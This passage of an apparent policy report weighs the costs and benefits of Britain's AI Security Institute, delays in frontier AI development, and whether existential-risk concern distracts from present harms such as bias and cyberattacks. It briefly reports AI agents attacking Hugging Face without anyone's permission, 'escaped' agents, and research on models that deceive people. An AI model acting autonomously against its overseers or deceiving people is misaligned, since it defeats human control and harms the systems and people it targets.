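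Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and AISI's work removes one hundredth of that risk. Valuing the lives of Britain's 70 million people at £2 million each, twice the figure in the earlier example of an incident-reporting scheme, puts the loss at £140 trillion. The benefit of AISI's work is then:

£140 trillion × 0.1% × 1/100 = £1.4 billion

Based on figures from WSOC-TV, AISI costs about £0.6 billion over ten years, which is less than half the benefit. The cost would equal the benefit if the risk were about 0.043%.

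| Chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Benefit of removing one hundredth of it | Covers £0.6 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £0.14 billion | No |
| 0.03% (the most that the 2022 superforecasters' medians imply) | £0.42 billion | No |
| 0.1% | £1.4 billion | Yes |
| 0.2% (AI experts in 2022, interpolated) | £2.8 billion | Yes |
| 10% (Evan Hubinger's lower bound) | £140 billion | Yes |

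The £2 million value per life is debatable. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to fund recommends paying £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life. At that rate, saving someone with forty healthy years left would be worth £0.8 million to £1.2 million, and the benefit at a 0.1% risk would be £0.56 billion to £0.84 billion. The lower figure is slightly less than AISI's cost. But Shulman and Thornley think such thresholds have no principled basis. The US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million per life, which would make the benefit more than four times £1.4 billion.

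The probability of extinction matters most, because published estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more. But the least-known input is the one hundredth by which a testing institute is assumed to lower that risk. Nobody has measured this effect, and tests protect people only if a developer or minister acts on the results. Testing could even raise the risk if reassuring results made companies careless. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, which AISI's work may also help to prevent.

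### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the value of future generations. Doing so would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. They instead use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

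Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. They propose American programmes against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

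If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people in a world of fewer than 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. The programmes would therefore save an average of about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programmes pass the test even if it counts only the benefit to them.

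The result is less relevant to AI than it seems, because most of the roughly $320 billion of costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for defences against pandemics, and only up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The AI spending should be assessed separately. At a value of $646 billion for each 0.1 percentage points of risk removed, $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is roughly one seven-hundredth of the ten-year AI risk that Ord's figure implies, which is a low threshold for someone who accepts his figure.

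The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence for it. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

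### A share of national income

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer, assuming that companies will build it anyway. He starts from Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while limiting deaths from a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, accepts that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. His model gives this rule for the best share of income to spend, s:

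s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American officials value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and s is slightly less.

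Jones then replaces the fixed η with a curve on which each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He places no value on future generations in this calculation.

| Assumptions | Best spending, per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
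| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as numerous as people today, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

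These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person, but lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 version of the model, Jones seems to weigh one year's lost consumption against the protection from ten years of spending. Counting the cost of all ten years, with nothing else changed, reduces optimal spending in the baseline case to zero. Spending would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%, or if future people's lives were also counted. Including one future generation makes optimal spending about 5% of GDP a year.

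AISI may still be worth its cost, because the British calculation assumes that its work is far more effective than Jones's baseline curve implies. AISI's £0.6 billion is about 0.02% of Britain's annual GDP. On Jones's curve, spending that share would remove about 0.007% of the risk, compared with the 1% assumed above. The first testers and researchers probably achieve much more per pound than a programme that costs a sixth of GDP, but nobody knows whether they achieve 140 times more.

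*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the probability is as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun puts it. But that is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk entirely, which no known programme can do.

A government might also spend less as its estimate of the risk rises. Planners give less weight to distant benefits partly because people may not live to enjoy them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) applies this reasoning to extinction. If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every year, a benefit fifty years away has only about a 60% chance of reaching anyone, so protecting the distant future seems less worthwhile. The effect is much weaker for a programme that removes the danger permanently, because the people it saves would no longer face the same risk every year.

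### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the more expensive choice, whether to develop AI at all. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asks how large a chance people should accept.

The answer depends on how much people gain from extra consumption when they are already well off. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Rapid growth then brings large gains for as long as it lasts, and Jones (2025) reports in a set of slides that people should accept a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, or less, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or below, because rich people gain little from consuming more but would lose the rest of their lives.

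Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates, people should accept an existential risk of about 25%, even if each doubling of consumption adds only a quarter as much to wellbeing as the one before. Dying of cancer and being killed by AI are equally bad for someone who wants to stay alive, so a large fall in the first risk can make up for a large rise in the second.

| Source | What each doubling of consumption adds | What AI brings | Highest acceptable risk |
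|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | As much as the last | 10% growth | 33% |
| Jones | Half as much as the last, or less | 10% growth | 2% or less |
| Jones | A quarter as much as the last | 10% growth and half the death rate | About 25% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | About 70% as much as the last | 30% growth | 0.28% |

The last row has faster growth than any of Jones's cases, and consumption loses value more slowly than in his two cautious ones, yet its limit is the lowest. So the models must differ in other important ways, probably including how they value survival. A minister who used one of these limits without checking its assumptions could justify almost any policy.

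Jones's comparison with cancer suits one selfish person better than a country. Someone who dies of cancer leaves behind family, institutions and later generations, but extinction would leave nobody. A 25% risk of extinction might be worth taking for a seventy-year-old with heart disease and still be a very bad risk for that person's grandchildren.

The model also assumes that people make one decision together. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post that develops the argument, calls this "a big if". In reality, competing companies decide what to build, and each gets the profits from a faster launch while everyone shares the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes economists for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, rather than asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

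Perhaps the most important omission is the option to wait, which might let society get most of the benefits a few years later at less risk. Another post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to Jones's model. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions where the original table did not.

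### Waiting in order to learn

A delay is worth more if people use it to learn something. Suppose launching a technology now has a 95% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 5% chance of a loss worth 100. The expected gain is 4.5. Waiting a year means losing 2, but if researchers find out during that year whether the technology is safe, society can launch it only if it is safe, and the expected gain rises to 7.5. If they learn nothing, the expected gain falls to 2.5.

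Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a fuller model in which society learns about the dangers over time and can adopt the technology in some sectors before others. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up as people learn more. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

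In this model, companies will adopt AI too quickly if they don't bear the full cost of the damage. A uniform rule for the whole economy helps but generally isn't enough. A tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors might work best, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*.

This is good advice for AI in hospitals or banks, where a regulator can begin with a few low-risk uses. It is less useful against a loss of control during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Gans (2024) cautions more generally that nobody can be sure the feared harms will happen, or that regulating AI alone would reduce them.

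### Britain's hopes for growth

In 2024 the House of Lords committee wanted the government to "rebalance" its strategy towards opportunity. It warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. It asked for more computing power, better skills, support for university spin-offs and a study of whether Britain should build its own language model.

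The Labour government took up much of this in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the plan's 50 recommendations, which include expanding publicly owned computing power twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI growth zones" where companies can get permission for data centres faster. He also recommended continued support for AISI, treating testing and growth as compatible.

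When the government launched the plan, it cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it. In 2025, economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries such as Britain and the United States. Daron Acemoglu, who also worked on the adoption model, was much more cautious in 2024, expecting AI to raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over a decade.

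We can use these figures to estimate roughly what a delay would cost Britain. If the gains start a year late, GDP is lower in every later year by one year's worth of extra growth. The table adds up that loss over ten years, for an economy of about £3 trillion, and divides it by the £140 trillion used earlier.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Extra growth per year | Cost of a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk that would justify it |
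|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, upper limit | 1.5 points | £450 billion | 0.32 points |
| OECD, upper end | 1.3 points | £390 billion | 0.28 points |
| OECD, lower end | 0.4 points | £120 billion | 0.09 points |
| Acemoglu, applied to Britain | 0.07 points | £20 billion | 0.014 points |

Someone who puts the ten-year risk at 10% should accept a year's delay if it removes about a thirtieth of that risk, even on the IMF's figure. On the same figure, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject the delay even if it removes the risk completely, but on Acemoglu's figure they should accept it if it removes about a seventh of the risk. So among people who doubt that AI will cause extinction, those who also doubt that it will bring much growth have less reason to oppose a delay than those who expect an economic boom.

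The table probably overstates the cost of pausing work on new models, because businesses have not yet made full use of existing models and could keep adopting them during a pause. But the table would understate the cost if the next models brought growth near the 10% a year in Jones's example.

### What the delays of 2026 cost

Until 2026 there was little evidence of what a slowdown would cost an AI company. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also held back the general release of some new models and moved technical staff to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the postponed launches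 "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that delaying training is cheap. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, and that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Nobody outside the company can check the original training date.

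An earlier delay gives a better idea of the commercial cost. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a company's lead. But if customers switch to a rival's model, the rival gains much of the income Anthropic loses, and the economy may lose very little.

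Patients could lose much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants AI companies to slow down. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study systems that deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

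Amodei's two beliefs can be weighed against each other. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.37% of the world's population. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if we counted years of life, since most people who die in a normal year are old. Amodei's case depends on how much a delay would lower the risk, but he doesn't give an estimate.

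Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Tech Trenches reports that he wants every leading American developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it can still use the model for safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

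### Slowing down alone

A country that slows AI development alone may pay the whole cost and get little of the benefit. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so more than 99% of the lives saved by any fall in extinction risk would be in other countries. The risk might also hardly fall, since companies in the United States and China would carry on developing AI. Britain would lose income and investment, and other governments would have less reason to listen to a country with no important AI companies.

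President Trump makes a blunter version of this argument for the United States. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back Chinese AI. Each side could point to the other as a reason not to slow down.

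Amodei accepts part of the argument, since he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he also wants an extra year or two, and American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the United States gave up its entire lead, at least some of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that slow Chinese companies down. He proposes pursuing both.

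Lifland (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead allows. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

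A temporary pause with a diplomatic purpose is a good reply to the claim that slowing down first must mean surrender. But it depends on China treating the pause as an offer rather than a chance to catch up, and on American companies being able to restart quickly. A country with a six-month lead would risk too much by pausing for a year to find out whether both conditions hold.

Shulman and Thornley show why an agreement would be worth the effort. They imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. The same holds for a slowdown, and companies in countries that slow down together also don't lose customers to one another.

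Britain can do little to slow American or Chinese companies, but it can prepare without slowing its own economy. British firms can keep using existing models while AISI tests new ones and Parliament drafts emergency powers. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build this capacity early, even though they expect AI's benefits to outweigh its harms. They warn that a government that waits until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

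## Does attention to existential risk take away from present harms?

Preparing for an AI disaster takes ministers' time, public money and scarce technical staff that could instead go to helping people AI is already harming. Criminals use AI to commit fraud, carry out cyber attacks and make child abuse images, others use it to spread disinformation, and some organisations use it to make decisions that discriminate. Many critics think talk of extinction distracts from these harms, and several witnesses said so to the House of Lords committee in its 2023 inquiry.

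"Distraction" can mean that the public worries less about present harms after hearing about extinction. It can also mean that governments and researchers give those harms less time and money, or that AI companies use warnings about extinction to get rules that suit them. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

### What the critics fear

In May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton had begun to warn about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to science fiction "dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years, and that those were the problems that deserved attention.

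*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial from the following month, describes how the distraction might work. The idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) similarly finds a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. Both complaints are mainly about governments and companies, not the public's worries.

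### Public concern

The best experiments, however, are about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested 10,800 people in three online studies. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

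The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2, May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
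| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative numbers, but only one does, with a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. After they allowed for this, the fall just missed the threshold, at 5.1%. Study 3 did not reproduce it, and the published figures for that study imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large.

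Study 2 was also the only one with British participants. Luck is probably the better explanation for its result, but the study is worth repeating in Britain, particularly since all three studies took place before the AI attacks and warnings of 2026.

The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from reading such stories for months. People who sign up for paid online surveys may not be typical of the public, even in samples balanced for gender and ideology. More importantly, a participant can rate every danger eight out of ten, but a minister with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the results count against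 distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### News, research and Parliament

News coverage gives the critics little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines English-language reporting in 27 countries and finds that existential risk was a small part of it, behind social, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead only of environmental risks. The proportion may well have risen since, as the study came out more than a year before Anthropic's researchers made headlines by warning of extinction.

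AI safety research has not grown at the expense of AI ethics research overall. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which covers discrimination and privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. At the main technical conferences, however, the share for ethics had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

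Very little of the safety research was directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Most were about how models work internally, how people can attack them, and how to train them to behave. Some researchers may have chosen these subjects because they fear a loss of control, so 28 is a minimum. But the growth of AI safety research is a poor measure of how much attention researchers give to extinction.

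There is less evidence about parliaments. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers debates about AI and work in 33 of them, and finds that job losses and insecure incomes made up 53% of the discussion of threats. But debates about work can't show how much time politicians spend discussing extinction. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared debates about AI in general across the American, European, Singaporean and Swiss legislatures, but did not include the British one.

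Britain's record on legislation is more informative. The Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that such a bill would probably do little about existing systems such as ChatGPT. The bill had still not appeared by January 2026, when a member of the Lords complained in a debate that the government had stalled (Westminster Brief, *AI systems risks*). Meanwhile, an act on data gave the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, new powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses.

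Concern about existential risk has led to no legislation, so it can hardly have displaced legislation on present harms. But the witness was partly right, because a promised bill about future models gives ministers an excuse to put off a wider one.

### Corporate influence

AI companies helped put existential risk on Britain's agenda. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a public statement about extinction and met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), they discussed how severe the risk was and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced the summit the next month. Of its four sessions on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and equality.

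The companies did not come up with the idea of a summit; a Lords committee had suggested something similar in 2018. The meeting with Sunak also does not show that the companies wanted to hide present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three questions about each supposed effect: whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. A simpler explanation for the rise in AI investment, for example, is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction. Companies also have a reason to care about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

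These are good replies to the claim that doomsday talk creates hype, but they are weaker against Nature's complaint about who gets heard, because three chief executives did get heard. But their access doesn't depend on existential risk. In February 2025 the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth and public services, and it would presumably have wanted that agreement whatever anyone thought about extinction.

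AI companies have the most influence over their own safety policies. Silva points out that most of these policies require action if a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could escape human control, but not if it treats racial groups unequally. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The companies have clearly ranked some harms above others, although most people would prioritize weapons and hacking even if nobody believed in existential risk.

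### Why AISI dropped bias

When Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

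The institute's new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and people already suffer the last three. Loss of control was not on the list, though we would expect it at the top if existential risk had pushed bias out. The institute also got a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including ways to stop abusers from making images with AI. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, mentioned danger from AI models themselves only towards the end, as one of the "risks of tomorrow".

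National security and crime therefore displaced bias, and critics saw it that way at the time. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports their fear that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing". Disinformation, Full Fact's main concern, was also missing from the new list.

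Kyle denied that much had changed, and wrote that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, but Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The institute may have done little work on bias even when bias was part of its remit.

In a letter to a committee of MPs, Kyle said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He gave no budget for either, so it is unclear whether the work had moved or shrunk.

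Other governments have similar priorities. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, but that much of it concerns technical matters such as reliability and resistance to attack. Governments have done less about surveillance, intimidation and discrimination.

### Who gets the money

Britain does not appear to publish comparable figures for what it spends on addressing each kind of AI harm. AISI costs roughly £60 million a year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the law against discrimination in Great Britain, has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years (transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

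AISI's money pays for work on fraud, hacking and child abuse images as well as existential risk. The EHRC's pays for action on every kind of discrimination, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Their budgets therefore don't show that Britain spends more than three times as much on existential risk as on discrimination. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but they work on subjects from online safety to broadcasting.

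The dates also count against the distraction claim. The EHRC's budget freeze began eleven years before British ministers took up existential risk, so something else must have caused it. A witness to the same committee blamed the government's generally "uncritical and deregulatory" attitude to AI, according to UK Parliament. On this account, the pursuit of growth is more likely than fear of extinction to compete with work on discrimination. Closing AISI would not by itself give the EHRC more money, because the Treasury could spend the savings on anything.

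Even if money did move from work on discrimination to work on existential risk, people would disagree about whether this was a distraction, because they disagree about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the ten-year risk at 5% might think the money well spent, while someone who puts it at one in a million would probably think it wasted.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

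Some measures help against both existential risk and present harms. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, said some of its online services were not working properly, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. Regular payments continued, and the department said it would not penalise claimants who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

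Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. This was an early assessment, and the government had not publicly identified the attackers or their tools.

The National Cyber Security Centre's account of other attacks that autumn is more useful for choosing remedies. Attackers had connected AI models to ordinary hacking software, so that a model could plan an attack, look at the results and try again. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. If the DWP attack was similar, fixing known weaknesses sooner might have stopped it.

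That repair would also help against AI agents that act without anyone's permission, like those that attacked Hugging Face in July, because it works the same way whatever the intruder's motive. The table compares several measures in this way.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Fix known weaknesses in public computer systems | Fewer successful attacks on services such as benefits | Fewer places for an escaped agent to break into |
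| Report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours | Other organisations can protect themselves | Officials may spot agents acting on their own |
| Test models' hacking ability before release | Defenders know what to expect | Officials learn how much damage a model could do |
| Check whether automated decisions disadvantage particular groups | Exposes discrimination | Very little |
| Delay the training of more capable models | Little effect on tools that criminals already have | Gives researchers more time to make models controllable |

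The first three would be worth considering even if there were no existential risk. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks it highly likely (80% to 90%, if it is using the probability yardstick) that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

Burnham used the attack to support his call for human control over AI that can improve itself. A present harm drew attention to a future one, the reverse of what the critics fear. He could still have neglected the present harm, since an international agreement on self-improving AI would do nothing for the DWP's computers. But he also ordered an expert review of the department and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government.

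Reducing present harms may also lower existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to society now could make other existential risks worse. Disinformation, for example, might make it harder for governments to co-operate in a pandemic. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan also argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The link is plausible for some harms, but it is a poor reason to act on discrimination, which would be wrong even if it had no effect on humanity's survival.

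### Why discrimination is different

Stephenson told the human rights committee that the tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, the person had not permanently left. Some might have come home across the Irish land border, and others might never have taken their flight.

AISI could test the most advanced models for years without finding an error like this, because the problem was in the travel data. Finding it takes people who know how the benefit works and can check the decisions against claimants' actual circumstances. Safety researchers rarely do this kind of work. According to Silva, about 1% of safety papers use data from participants, compared with about 10% of ethics papers, and 0.4% use audits, compared with about 5% of ethics papers.

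Present harms also fall under different laws from existential risk. The Equality Act covers employers and service providers, while the Human Rights Act applies to public bodies. To use either, people first need to know that AI affected a decision about them, which can be difficult to find out. *The Government is blocking information about bias in the welfare system* (2023), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, accuses the DWP of preventing MPs from finding out whether the department's AI tools excluded vulnerable people from benefits. A department that has just suffered a cyber attack has another reason to keep its systems secret, so a push for security could make discrimination harder to expose.

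Safety measures can also cause discrimination directly. Silva cites papers which found that toxic-language filters, and some training meant to make models behave well, harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A developer who tested only whether a filter blocked dangerous requests would miss this harm.

Parliament could address present harms and existential risk in one law. In September 2026 the human rights committee proposed a bill that would cover discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge decisions. The bill would also prohibit the development of very powerful AI systems such as superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has separately introduced a bill against superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI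 drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like his very rarely become law.

The committee also wants a single AI regulator. No regulator can currently test a model before its release or block the release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A single regulator with those powers could check a model for both dangerous hacking ability and bias, but it would need different specialists for each. Unless the law required both checks, a future minister could drop bias from the regulator's work as easily as Kyle dropped it from AISI's.
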